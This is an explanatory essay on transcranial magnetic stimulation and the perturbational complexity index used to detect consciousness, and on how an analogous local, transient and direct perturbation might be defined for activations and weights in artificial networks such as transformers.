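# Activation and weight perturbations as artificial analogues of a transcranial magnetic pulse

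## Magnetic stimulation, the complexity index and the parts of an artificial network

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) excites the brain from outside the head. A coil against the scalp carries a strong current for a few hundred microseconds, producing a magnetic pulse that induces an electric field in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) beneath the coil. One use of TMS is to test whether an unresponsive person is conscious. Researchers record how the cortex reacts to the pulse and calculate a score for the reaction's complexity, called the perturbational complexity index (PCI). PCI is high in people who are awake and low in people in deep sleep or under most general anaesthetics.

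The complexity index measures how hard it is to compress a table of which parts of a system responded and when. The calculation is not specific to neurons, so it could also be applied to an artificial neural network if someone first perturbed the network in a way comparable to a TMS pulse. It is far from obvious what that perturbation should be. Choosing one requires some knowledge of what the clinical test does and which parts of an artificial network can be perturbed.

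### Why clinicians wanted a test that needs no answer

After a severe brain injury, doctors judge consciousness mainly by behaviour. The standard instrument, the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, has 23 items that range from reflexes to following commands and communicating. Doctors diagnose a vegetative state, now also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, when a patient is awake but shows only reflexes. A patient who sometimes acts purposefully, such as by following an object with the eyes, counts as minimally conscious.

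However, a conscious patient can follow an instruction only if they can hear it, understand it and move. People with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed, and some can communicate only by moving their eyes up and down. Dreamers have experiences but do not answer questions about them until they wake.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, measured how often the bedside examination misses patients who can follow instructions. At six centres, patients heard instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Of 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 showed brain activity that followed the instructions. About half of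 those 60 had already shown other signs of awareness, and the rest had looked unconscious.

Tests of this kind also miss people. Of 112 patients who responded to commands at the bedside, only 43 also did so on fMRI or EEG. The tests are demanding, since the patient has to remember the task and keep doing it for minutes. A negative result is therefore much less informative than a positive one, so clinicians wanted a measure that doesn't require the patient to do anything.

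### From the pulse to a number

In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues used TMS to stimulate the premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements, and recorded the response with EEG as volunteers passed from wakefulness into sleep. In wakefulness, a first response appeared at the stimulated site after about 15 milliseconds, and a sequence of waves then moved to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-rapid eye movement (NREM) sleep, the phase that includes deep sleep, the first response was stronger but died out quickly and did not spread.

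Spread alone would make a poor index, though. Later experiments by the same group found that an unconscious brain can also respond almost everywhere at once, with every region doing much the same thing. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, designed PCI to give a low score in both cases. The procedure has six steps:

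1. The operator delivers 100 or more pulses to one site, roughly two seconds apart, while 60 electrodes record the EEG.
2. A computer averages the recordings, lined up on the moment of the pulse. Ongoing brain activity bears no fixed relation to that moment, so most of it cancels out.
3. A model of the head converts the averaged scalp voltages into estimated currents at thousands of points on the cortex.
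4. A statistical test compares the current at each point and moment with what chance fluctuation would produce. It yields a 1 where the pulse evoked significant activity and a 0 elsewhere. The result is a table with a row for each point on the cortex and a column for each instant in the first 300 milliseconds or so.
5. A compression algorithm, Lempel–Ziv, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the table.
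6. A final division corrects the count for the size of the table and for the share of ones in it.

Two short strings illustrate the fifth step. The algorithm reads from left to right and starts a new piece whenever it meets a stretch that it cannot copy from what came before. It splits 01010101 into three pieces: a 0, a 1, and a repetition of that pair to the end. It splits 01101001 into five, although both strings contain four ones and four zeros.

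The correction in the sixth step has an exact form. If the table has $L$ entries, of which a fraction $p_1$ are ones, and the algorithm counts $c_L$ patterns, then

$$\mathrm{PCI} = c_L\,\frac{\log_2 L}{L\,H(L)}, \qquad H(L) = -p_1\log_2 p_1 - (1-p_1)\log_2(1-p_1).$$

The source entropy $H(L)$ depends only on the share of ones. It equals 1 when half the entries are ones and about 0.47 when a tenth of them are. A table with few ones compresses well because it is mostly zeros, and dividing by $H(L)$ removes most of this effect. For a very large table, a pattern with no regularity scores 1. The correction fails when there is hardly any response, so researchers set the score to 0 if the source entropy is so low that chance could account for the ones.

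The table compresses well if the response is confined to one spot, because little happens outside a few rows, or if the response is the same everywhere, because the rows are nearly identical. A high score requires many regions to respond differently from one another.

The brain produces complicated activity without a pulse, but noise is also hard to compress, so a high complexity score for spontaneous activity could reflect noise. Static on an untuned television, for example, would score very highly. Averaging over many pulses removes activity that the pulse did not cause, which Casali and colleagues give as the main advantage of PCI over measures of spontaneous activity. The average estimates the evoked response, which is the difference between what a system does after a perturbation and what it would have done without it. In a brain, nobody can observe what would have happened without a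 given pulse, so the procedure needs many pulses.

### What the scores look like

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 52 people. The ranges they found were as follows:

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol, intermediate sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Propofol, anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
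| Xenon, anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Among healthy people, scores from those who were awake did not overlap with scores from those who had lost consciousness. One volunteer was also recorded during rapid eye movement sleep, scored 0.46, and reported a dream on waking.

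The most useful data for finding an artificial counterpart to the pulse come from experiments that varied the pulse itself. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.51 while awake, with an induced field of 90 volts per metre. In NREM sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response, while a field of 160 volts per metre produced a slow wave that engaged much of the cortex for a few hundred milliseconds. The two sleep scores were almost the same, at 0.21 and 0.23, even though the second response was far larger. Across the healthy, awake volunteers, neither the stimulation site (the researchers used five) nor the intensity (80 to 160 volts per metre) had a significant effect on PCI. PCI is therefore fairly robust to changes in the pulse, at least within the narrow range that a TMS coil can deliver and as long as the pulse evokes a significant response.

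Clinicians needed a threshold to use the index for diagnosis. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set one using 150 healthy or communicative people, whose reports could confirm whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. When they applied it to patients who could not communicate, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients scored above it, as did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state.

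In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues in Moscow repeated the test on 24 new patients with the same equipment and the same cutoff of 0.31. They took each patient's highest score across the stimulated sites. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff, as did one patient who had emerged from that state and 4 of the 11 patients whom the bedside examination had classed as unresponsive. Casarotto was one of the two people who analysed the recordings, so the replication was not fully independent, but neither analyst knew the diagnoses. The team could stimulate only one site in half of the patients, which may have made some scores too low.

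The four unresponsive patients with high scores may have been conscious without being able to show it, which is what the test is meant to detect, or the index may have misclassified them. No independent check exists. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of the four. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved, which is compatible with either explanation. The same uncertainty applies to individual cases such as the intensive-care patient in *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (2026), by Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, in whom TMS with EEG suggested consciousness after other advanced tests had found no sign of it.

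A lower PCI score does not by itself indicate less consciousness. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people with schizophrenia had lower PCI than healthy controls, both in a first episode and in chronic illness, although they were awake.

The other limit is theoretical. PCI grew out of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a particular kind of causal integration. But Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that the PCI results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well. The results arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised processes. The case for PCI therefore rests mostly on its record in humans. The cutoff of 0.31 comes from human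 brains, using one kind of stimulation and one recording method, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to anything else.

### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of many small ones, each done by a unit loosely modelled on a neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, the stored strength of the connection the number came through, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule to the sum, such as keeping it if it is positive and outputting zero otherwise. The result is the unit's activation.

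Suppose a unit has two incoming connections, with weights 0.5 and −1. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 0.5 and so is the activation. If the inputs are 1 and 1, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. The activation changed because the inputs did, while the weights stayed the same. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and they then stay fixed while the network runs. The network computes new activations on every run and keeps them only as long as the calculation requires.

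Designers usually arrange units in layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layers before it. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In the simplest networks, called feedforward, signals move in one direction, so a disturbance in a middle layer can affect only later layers before it leaves through the output. In a recurrent network, the activations at one time step are among the inputs at the next, so a disturbance can circulate for many steps. The cortex has dense loops between regions, which makes it more like a recurrent network.

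Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which fit neither description neatly. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + f(x_{\text{before}}),$$

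where $f$ stands for whatever the layer computes. Because layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it, a number that enters the stream early is still part of the total at the end, unless some later layer happens to cancel it.

A layer contributes through ordinary units, which work on each position separately, and through attention, the only part of the calculation that moves information between positions. For each position, attention computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of its value attention adds to the stream at the query's position.

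The network is roughly like a grid in which each column is a token and each row is a layer, with the first layer at the bottom. The residual stream runs up each column, and attention carries information from left to right, from earlier tokens to later ones. A change to one square can therefore affect the squares above it in the same column and squares higher up in the columns to its right. Within a single forward pass, it cannot affect anything below it or to its left.

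The sheet grows as the model generates text. The model produces a probability for every possible next token at the top of the last column. The software picks a token, puts it at the foot of a new column, and runs another forward pass to fill that column in. It does not recalculate the old columns, because it has stored their keys and values, which are all the new column needs from them. A transformer has no loops within a forward pass, but the stored keys and values and the newly picked token both carry information from one pass to the next. A disturbance that seems to be over when a pass ends may therefore affect later passes through either route.

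A TMS coil induces an electric field, and the clinician chooses only where to apply it, at what angle, how strongly and with what shape of pulse. Someone who studies an artificial network can edit every number in it. They can add to an activation, hold it at a fixed value, delete it or replace it with one from another run. They can also change a weight temporarily or permanently, or leave the inside of the network alone and change a word of the input. Each of these changes produces a response that one could convert to ones and zeros and compress, so the experimenter has to decide which change corresponds to the magnetic pulse.

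## What a magnetic pulse does to neurons and how modellers write it as an equation

A TMS operator controls only the coil, and several steps lie between the coil's current and the EEG response. An artificial counterpart to the pulse could copy any of these steps: the electric field, the current across cell membranes, the burst of activity that follows, or the silence that often comes after the burst. These would be very different operations on an artificial network. For example, copying the burst would mean adding activity and copying the silence would mean removing it, though a single pulse can produce both within a few tenths of a second.

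### From the coil to the first spikes

Momi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TMS-evoked responses are driven by recurrent large-scale network dynamics*, put the coil's magnetic field at 1.5 to 2 tesla, roughly the strength of the field in a hospital MRI scanner. Skin and bone do not weaken it. What excites neurons is the induced electric field, which Romero, Davare and colleagues (2019), in *Neural effects of transcranial magnetic stimulation at the single-cell level*, calculated from

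$$E = -\frac{\partial A}{\partial t} - \nabla\varphi.$$

$A$ is the magnetic vector potential, one way of describing the coil's magnetic field, and the first term is its rate of change. The second term comes from electric charge that gathers where tissues of different conductivity meet. A constant current, however strong, would make the first term zero, so the current has to change fast. In Romero and colleagues' experiments, it took 100 microseconds to rise. The whole pulse lasted 250 microseconds with one stimulator and a millisecond with the second. The second stimulator's pulse had a short, strong phase followed by a longer, weaker one in the opposite direction. Every TMS pulse reverses direction in this way, so it transfers no net charge.

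An induced field of 100 volts per metre, within the range of the PCI experiments, amounts to a difference of 0.1 volts over a millimetre, about as large as the voltage swing in a nerve impulse.

Neurons communicate by impulses called spikes, which have a fixed size and travel along the neuron's output fibre, the axon. A spike starts when the voltage across the cell membrane passes a threshold. The consensus paper *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain* (Siebner, Funke and colleagues, 2022) concludes that TMS triggers spikes in axons and not in cell bodies. Cell bodies respond too slowly to follow so short a pulse. Measurements of how the threshold changes with pulse length give similar results for the motor cortex and for nerves in the limbs, which consist of axons.

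Where on the axon the spike starts is less clear. Siebner and colleagues find it most plausible that the spike starts at the axon's far ends, especially those that point along the electric field. Bends in axons just below the cortex are another candidate. Either way, the field's direction matters as well as its strength, so turning the coil excites a different set of neurons even if the field peaks at the same spot.

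TMS also excites inhibitory neurons, which reduce the firing of the neurons they connect to. One sign of this is that a pulse too weak to move a muscle reduces the muscle's response to a stronger pulse shortly afterwards. So even the direct effect of a pulse mixes excitation and inhibition.

The spikes then travel forward to other neurons and backward to their own cell bodies. Forward spikes excite further neurons through synapses, the junctions between cells. *The contribution of transcranial magnetic stimulation in the functional evaluation of microcircuits* (Di Lazzaro and Ziemann, 2013) describes how an electrode over the spinal cord in the neck can record this spread. A single pulse to the motor cortex sends a series of volleys down the cord about 1.5 milliseconds apart. The earliest comes from axons that the pulse excited directly, and the later ones from neurons that other neurons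 excited. The wiring of the cortex therefore starts to shape the response within a few milliseconds.

### What electrodes beside the neurons recorded

Recording single neurons during TMS is difficult because the pulse induces voltages in the electrode wires that drown out the neurons' signals. Li, Virtanen and colleagues (2017), in *Lifting the veil on the dynamics of neuronal activities*, built an amplifier that recovered within a millisecond and used it in the motor cortex of anaesthetised rats. When the induced current flowed from back to front, neurons fired in two quick bursts, at 1.2–1.6 and 3.2–4.2 milliseconds. When the current flowed from the midline outwards, they hardly fired in the first 6 milliseconds. The pulse moved the rat's foreleg in both cases.

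After that, the direction of the current made little difference. Firing peaked at around 20 milliseconds, paused for a long time, then rebounded. The whole sequence lasted about 300 milliseconds. Stronger pulses increased the firing in both active phases and deepened the pause. Li and colleagues suggest that the peak at 20 milliseconds comes from signals that have travelled to deeper structures and back, but they did not test this.

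Anaesthesia could have exaggerated the pause. Romero and colleagues avoided this by recording from two awake macaques as the animals reached for and grasped an object. The team recorded 538 neurons in a part of the parietal cortex that is active during grasping. They stimulated at 60% and 120% of the motor threshold, which is the weakest pulse that makes a resting hand or wrist move. Pulses at 60% had very little effect. Pulses at 120% changed the firing of 132 of the 476 neurons in the main experiment. Of these, 77% fired more, 17% fired less, and the rest did both in turn.

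Affected neurons typically fired a burst that ended within 50 milliseconds. Their firing rate rose by an average of 27 spikes per second between 10 and 80 milliseconds after the pulse, or about two extra spikes per neuron. One neuron fired a burst, was inhibited for about 50 milliseconds, and then had a second excitation that lasted until 250 milliseconds.

A model of the monkey's head predicted that the pulse would excite a region about 20 millimetres across, but the increase in firing was confined to a region less than 2 millimetres across. Sites 1 millimetre from the centre sometimes showed no significant response, and even at the centre only 64% of the neurons responded.

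I would not treat 2 millimetres as settled, because the evidence comes from one brain area in two animals, and the electrodes recorded nothing usable in the first 10 milliseconds.

The firing of neurons outside the small region became more rhythmic at frequencies below 10 hertz, but these neurons did not fire more often. A pulse can thus add spikes in a very small area while affecting spike timing over a much wider one.

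A magnetic pulse to the cortex can affect neurons deep in the brain. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex modulates single-neuron activity*, Dickey, Hassan and colleagues (2026) stimulated the left prefrontal cortex of four neurosurgical patients while recording 185 neurons in deep structures on both sides of the brain. Of these neurons, 46% responded. In the striatum and thalamus, probable inhibitory cells began firing more about 8 milliseconds after the pulse, peaked at 80–100 milliseconds and stayed more active for up to a second. Probable excitatory cells fired less, and this change was later and slower.

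A pulse of a fraction of a millisecond can therefore have effects that last a thousand times longer. Repeated pulses can have more lasting effects. *Transcranial magnetic stimulation with intracranial recording in humans and primates* (Tsang, Tatz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 13 studies, reports changes in brain rhythms up to 40 minutes after some repetitive protocols. An artificial counterpart to a single pulse should not cause lasting changes of this kind.

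### Added activity, noise or a temporary lesion

Researchers have described the pulse as added activity, as noise, and as a "virtual lesion" that briefly disables a piece of cortex. Added activity suggests injecting a fixed vector into an artificial network's activations, noise suggests injecting random numbers, and a lesion suggests ablation.

The earliest recordings suggest that a pulse adds neural activity. *Understanding the Effects of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Neuronal Circuits* describes an experiment in which neurons of awake monkeys fired within a millisecond of the pulse. In the study by Romero and colleagues, most of the neurons that responded fired more.

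But the pulse does not add a fixed amount to a neuron's activity. In a control experiment with 62 neurons, Romero and colleagues compared pulses at the moment the monkey lifted its hand, when the neurons were fairly quiet, with pulses 400 milliseconds later, when they were active during the grasp. Activity peaked lower after the later pulses, whereas a fixed addition would have made it peak higher. The reason is unclear, since the neurons did not seem to be firing as fast as they could.

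The burst after a pulse is certainly "noise" in the sense that it has nothing to do with the task, but the word fits much less well if it means activity that differs randomly from one pulse to the next. One of the macaque neurons produced almost the same burst after each of eight pulses. The averaging step in PCI also relies on the response being repeatable. If every pulse evoked a new random pattern centred on zero, averaging over 100 pulses would shrink the pattern to about a tenth of its size. A better artificial counterpart would be a random vector that the experimenter draws once and then reuses.

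The evidence for a virtual lesion comes largely from behaviour. People often fail to see a briefly flashed image if a pulse reaches the visual cortex 50 to 150 milliseconds later. The macaques took longer to grasp the object if the pulse came just after they lifted their hand, and their grasping neurons were less active than normal 300 to 700 milliseconds after the lift.

But adding activity can also produce this kind of disruption. *Spike suppression in a local cortical circuit induced by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Miyawaki, Shinozaki and Okada, 2012) simulated a small patch of visual cortex and modelled the pulse purely as an excitatory current. The current suppressed the neurons' response to an image if it arrived within a limited period after the visual signal. The suppression was significantly larger in connected neurons than in isolated ones, which suggests that much of it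 came from neurons inhibiting one another. The basic circuit reproduced only the early part of the period in which a pulse stops people from seeing the image. Reproducing the later part required either strong excitatory loops or a sustained excitatory input.

On this account, the added activity causes the lesion, so the two descriptions are compatible. Ablation would still be a poor copy of the pulse, because it produces no initial burst and normally lasts for the whole run.

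Another reason not to build the silence into the perturbation is that an experimenter who did so would be imposing on the artificial network something the test is supposed to detect. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of eight people with epilepsy who received electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. When they were awake, the response kept a fixed relation to the pulse for about half a second. In NREM sleep, the same initial activation led to a silent period, and the activity that resumed afterwards no longer had a fixed relation to the pulse. This silence is probably a large part of why PCI is low in sleep.

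The response depends on what the brain was doing when the pulse arrived. During the slow oscillations of deep sleep, cortical networks alternate between active and silent periods. Destexhe and colleagues describe how the same stimulus can start an active period if it arrives late in a silent one, or end an active period already under way. Forcing units to a set value regardless of their inputs would remove some of this dependence at the stimulated site.

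### The click and the tap on the scalp

TMS also affects the brain indirectly. The coil makes a loud click when it fires, and the pulse excites nerves in the scalp. Siebner and colleagues warn that these signals evoke responses in the areas that process sound and touch, and in networks involved in orienting and arousal. PCI covers a period long enough for a sound or a touch to affect the cortex, so some of the complexity in an EEG response could come from the person hearing and feeling the pulse.

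The single-cell recordings show that the coil's click cannot be the whole explanation. Turning the coil completely changed the early spikes in the rats, though it should have left the click much the same. A sound also seems unlikely to excite a patch of parietal cortex 2 millimetres across without exciting the tissue around it.

Sham pulses, which imitate the experience of TMS without properly stimulating the brain, are another way to separate the effects. *Dose-dependent power and connectivity modulation of low frequency oscillations* reports that in monkeys, stronger real pulses produced larger changes in low-frequency activity compared with sham pulses, both near the coil and far from it. This evidence is somewhat weaker because a stronger pulse usually also makes a louder click.

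When an experimenter changes an artificial network's activations directly, the network receives no sound or touch along with the perturbation, so the evoked response contains only what the perturbation caused.

### Current pulses in models of the brain

Modellers who simulate a TMS pulse have to decide which variable it changes. Miyawaki and colleagues added it to the equation for the voltage $V_i$ across the membrane of each neuron $i$:

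$$C_m\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -I_i^{m} + I_i^{\text{syn}} + I_i^{\text{aff}} + I^{\text{TMS}}.$$

The left side is the membrane's capacitance multiplied by how fast its voltage changes. On the right, $I_i^{m}$ is the current through the neuron's own channels, $I_i^{\text{syn}}$ is the current from other neurons in the patch, and $I_i^{\text{aff}}$ is the current that the image evokes. The pulse, $I^{\text{TMS}}$, is 30 microamperes per square centimetre for one millisecond. Every neuron receives the same amount because the patch is tiny compared with the field. With a typical capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, the pulse would raise the voltage by 30 millivolts if no other current flowed, which is normally enough to make a resting neuron fire.

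The pulse adds one more term to a sum, and all the neuron's usual inputs keep working. In an artificial unit, the closest equivalent is to add a number to the weighted sum of the inputs before the unit applies its rule. Adding the number to the activation instead can give a different result. In the earlier example, the unit's sum was −0.5, so its activation was 0. Adding 0.3 to the sum leaves the activation at 0, whereas adding 0.3 to the activation raises it to 0.3.

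The biology gives some support to both options. A neuron near its threshold is easier to excite, as if the pulse were added to the sum of its inputs. But if spikes start at the far ends of axons, a long way from where the neuron combines its inputs, the effect is more like adding to the output. The neurons in this model have no separate axon, so the model can't be used to decide between the two options.

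Whole-brain models represent each region by a few averaged quantities, rather than simulating single neurons, and connect the regions according to brain scans. In *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025) used a model with 998 nodes and applied a 2-millisecond stimulus to the 27 that made up one region of the parietal cortex. They ran 200 trials, each with a random starting state and stimulation time, and then calculated the perturbational complexity index (PCI) much as clinicians do. The response spread widely and varied from place to place when the parameters were tuned to produce more realistic brain activity. With the software's default parameters, it spread less and was more uniform.

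Other modellers have kept the stimulus fixed and changed the simulated brain. In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) switched a 68-region model between wake-like and sleep-like activity by changing how strongly excitatory neurons tire after firing. PCI was higher in the wake-like state. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* extends this approach to two kinds of anaesthesia, with 60 simulations of each condition, and reports lower responsiveness in the unconscious states.

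Destexhe and colleagues describe a simpler model, of a single region, in which the response to a pulse depended on the level of background input. The same 200-millisecond pulse produced a moderate response at the lowest of three levels and the largest response at the middle one. At the highest level, the model was already producing seizure-like oscillations and did not respond to the pulse.

Some models of TMS represent its effects without simulating a pulse. In *A hierarchy of timescales explains distinct effects of local inhibition*, each brain region is an oscillator with its own natural frequency, and the simulation represents inhibitory TMS by lowering the target region's natural frequency. This alters how the region behaves from then on, so it is more like changing a network's weights than its activations. It may be reasonable for protocols with lasting effects, but it is a poor model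 of a single pulse.

| Model | What the stimulus changes | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of visual cortex (Miyawaki and colleagues) | Current into every neuron | 1 ms |
| Whole brain, 998 nodes (Gaglioti and colleagues) | Stimulus to 27 nodes | 2 ms |
| Single region (described by Destexhe and colleagues) | Input to the region | 200 ms |
| Coupled oscillators (*A hierarchy of timescales*) | Natural frequency of one region | Lasting |

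The input's duration matters when borrowing one of these terms, because a 200-millisecond input would stay on for two thirds of the period that PCI covers, and the score would partly reflect the input itself.

Momi and colleagues fitted a whole-brain model to individual people's TMS–EEG recordings, and the PCI of the simulated responses closely tracked the PCI of the real ones ($R^2$ = 80%). In the model, they then cut all connections to and from the stimulated region 20, 50 or 100 milliseconds after a simulated pulse. If the later response came only from activity within that region, cutting the connections should not have changed it.

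Cutting these connections at 20 or 50 milliseconds clearly weakened the response. Momi and colleagues conclude that signals returning from the rest of the brain drive the response from about 100 milliseconds onwards, and that the earlier part is local. The boundary is probably not that sharp, since the early cuts also reduced activity between 50 and 100 milliseconds. The experiment also shows a sensible way to combine the two operations, using the added pulse to evoke the response and the lesion to help identify the connections it depends on.

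### A stimulation rule for artificial vision networks

The models above simulate brains, whereas Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, applied simulated stimulation to artificial networks trained to process images. The networks were topographic, meaning that each layer's units had positions on a flat sheet and training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex tend to.

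The stimulation they simulated was microstimulation, in which an electrode inside the brain delivers a train of small current pulses. They adopted a rule that Schrimpf and others had introduced in 2024, in work which found that topographic networks can predict how such interventions affect behaviour. The rule gives the change in activity $\Delta r$ of a unit at distance $d$ from the electrode:

$$\Delta r(d) = \min\left(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f_{\text{pulse}},\; r_{\max}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d}{\lambda(I)}\right).$$

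- $r_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline firing rate, which they set to 30 spikes per second.
- $f_{\text{pulse}}$ is the number of current pulses per second, and $\gamma$ converts it into an increase in firing.
- $r_{\max}$ is a ceiling of 200 spikes per second, which prevents unrealistically high activity.
- $\lambda(I)$ is the distance over which the effect falls to 37% of its value at the electrode. It grows with the current $I$, so stronger currents affect a wider area.

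If the pulses contribute 70 spikes per second, the change is 100 at the electrode, 37 at a distance of $\lambda$ and 14 at $2\lambda$. If the pulses come four times as fast, they contribute 280, but the ceiling limits the change at the electrode to 200, so it only doubles.

The rule adds activity and leaves the network's usual calculations in place. Its baseline is a constant, not the unit's current activity, so a busy unit receives the same addition as a quiet one. Romero and colleagues did not find this simple addition with TMS. Mehrer and colleagues themselves list whether to add to activity or multiply it as an open question.

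They tested the approach in two macaques with grids of electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps recognise objects. To match the model to each monkey, they showed the same images to both the model and the monkey, and looked for the position on the model's sheet where a simulated grid responded most like the real one. They then simulated stimulation at many sites, using sequences of seven images that changed gradually from one extreme to another, and picked the combinations of site and sequence that should shift the monkey's choices most. Finally, the monkeys judged which of the two extremes an image matched, with and without real stimulation.

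In the first experiment, the predicted shifts correlated with the observed ones ($r$ = 0.53 across both monkeys), although the observed shifts were not significantly greater than zero overall. The second experiment used more candidate sites but only one monkey, because the signal from the other's implant had deteriorated. Stimulation shifted this monkey's choices significantly, but the shifts barely correlated with the predictions ($r$ = 0.09). There was also no comparison with randomly chosen sites. The results are promising but fairly weak evidence for the approach as a whole, and even weaker evidence for the rule, since the predictions also depended on the network and on how well it matched the monkey's brain.

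The rule would need several changes before it could represent TMS. An electrode delivers a train of pulses to the tissue around its tip, whereas a TMS coil delivers one pulse whose field is nearly uniform across a small patch of cortex. The effect of that pulse depends on the field's direction, for which the rule has no term. The rule also has no term for time, so it cannot describe a burst followed by silence. Finally, it measures $d$ from each unit's position on a sheet, and the units of an ordinary language model have no such positions.

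## What local, transient and direct mean in an artificial network

A magnetic pulse is local because it excites a small patch of cortex, transient because it lasts a millisecond at most, and fairly direct because it mostly bypasses the senses. These terms need new definitions for a typical artificial network, which has no physical layout and measures time in calculation steps. The pulse also adds to whatever activity is already under way and carries no content that the operator has chosen.

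### Local

An edit is local if it changes few of the network's variables and those variables are close together on a stated measure of distance. Adding to the activations of ten units scattered across a network would change few variables, but it would not be local, because it would be more like stimulating with ten tiny coils than with one.

"Few" can mean more than one variable. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, mention "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables in a correlated way. TMS is extremely fat-handed, since one field excites many neurons together. Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Structure Learning*, discuss a similar problem with experiments that switch off one gene and accidentally affect others. They treat such an experiment as a simultaneous intervention on every gene it affects directly. In a network,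 the experimenter can likewise list every variable that the edit itself changes and treat any changes that result from these as part of the response. As a rough guide to size, the simulated pulse of Gaglioti and colleagues covered 27 of 998 nodes, or just under 3%.

Distance is harder to define. There are at least three candidates:

- **Position in the architecture.** Two units are close if they belong to the same layer and, in a transformer, to the same token.
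- **Wiring distance.** This is the smallest number of connections that separates two units. It works well in sparsely connected networks and badly in transformers, because the residual stream lets a unit in the first layer affect one in the last layer without any other unit in between. Almost everything is therefore close to everything else.
- **Distance on a trained map.** In the topographic networks of Mehrer and colleagues, training rewarded each layer for a high correlation between how similarly two units respond and $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the distance between them on the layer's sheet. Distance on the sheet is therefore partly a measure of how differently units respond. Most language models have no such map.

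Neighbouring neurons in the cortex are often connected and often respond alike, so a stimulus that is local on one of these measures tends to be local on the others. An edit to an artificial network may be local on one measure but widespread on another.

The most workable measure of locality in a transformer is position in the grid of layers and tokens. A model with 40 layers that reads 1,000 tokens has 40,000 such positions, so an edit to one of them is far more local than any magnetic pulse from a coil.

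### Transient and direct

An edit is transient if the experimenter changes the network's state once and then lets the network run by its usual rules. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the input and $F$ the rule that produces the next state. The experimenter adds $d$ at step $t_0$, so the perturbed run is

$$s'_{t_0} = s_{t_0} + d, \qquad s'_{t+1} = F(s'_t, u_t) \quad \text{for } t \ge t_0,$$

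and the evoked response is $r_t = s'_t - s_t$ for every step after $t_0$. The rule and the inputs are the same in both runs, so any difference that persists is response.

Most systems, including the brain, do not allow this subtraction, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that some claims about the run that was not performed are therefore untestable. In an artificial network, the experimenter can do both runs from the same starting state with the same random numbers. When a language model generates text, however, the perturbed run may pick a different word, which then becomes part of its input. The experimenter can count the effect of that word as part of the response, since the network produced it, or exclude it by feeding the same text to both runs.

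The definition of one step also needs stating, because it determines how brief an edit is. A magnetic pulse lasts at most a millisecond, which is at most 1/300 of the period that PCI covers. If each layer of a 40-layer transformer is one step, an edit at one layer takes up 1/40 of the depth, which is still brief but proportionally longer than the pulse.

The formula leaves out step $t_0$ because the difference there is just the edit. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares the activations of language models on clean and altered inputs, likewise leaves out layer 0, which directly reflects the altered input. Leaving out one layer is not enough for an edit to the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the stream carries $d$ to the last layer even if no layer reacts to it. A stricter measure would record only what each layer adds.

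An edit is direct if it changes an internal variable while the network's input stays the same. Eberhardt and Scheines similarly require an intervention to be a direct cause of its target and of nothing else. Changing a word in the prompt is not a direct edit of any internal unit, because the change reaches the unit only through the network's processing of the input. TMS is not entirely direct either, because the subject also hears the coil click and feels it tap the scalp.

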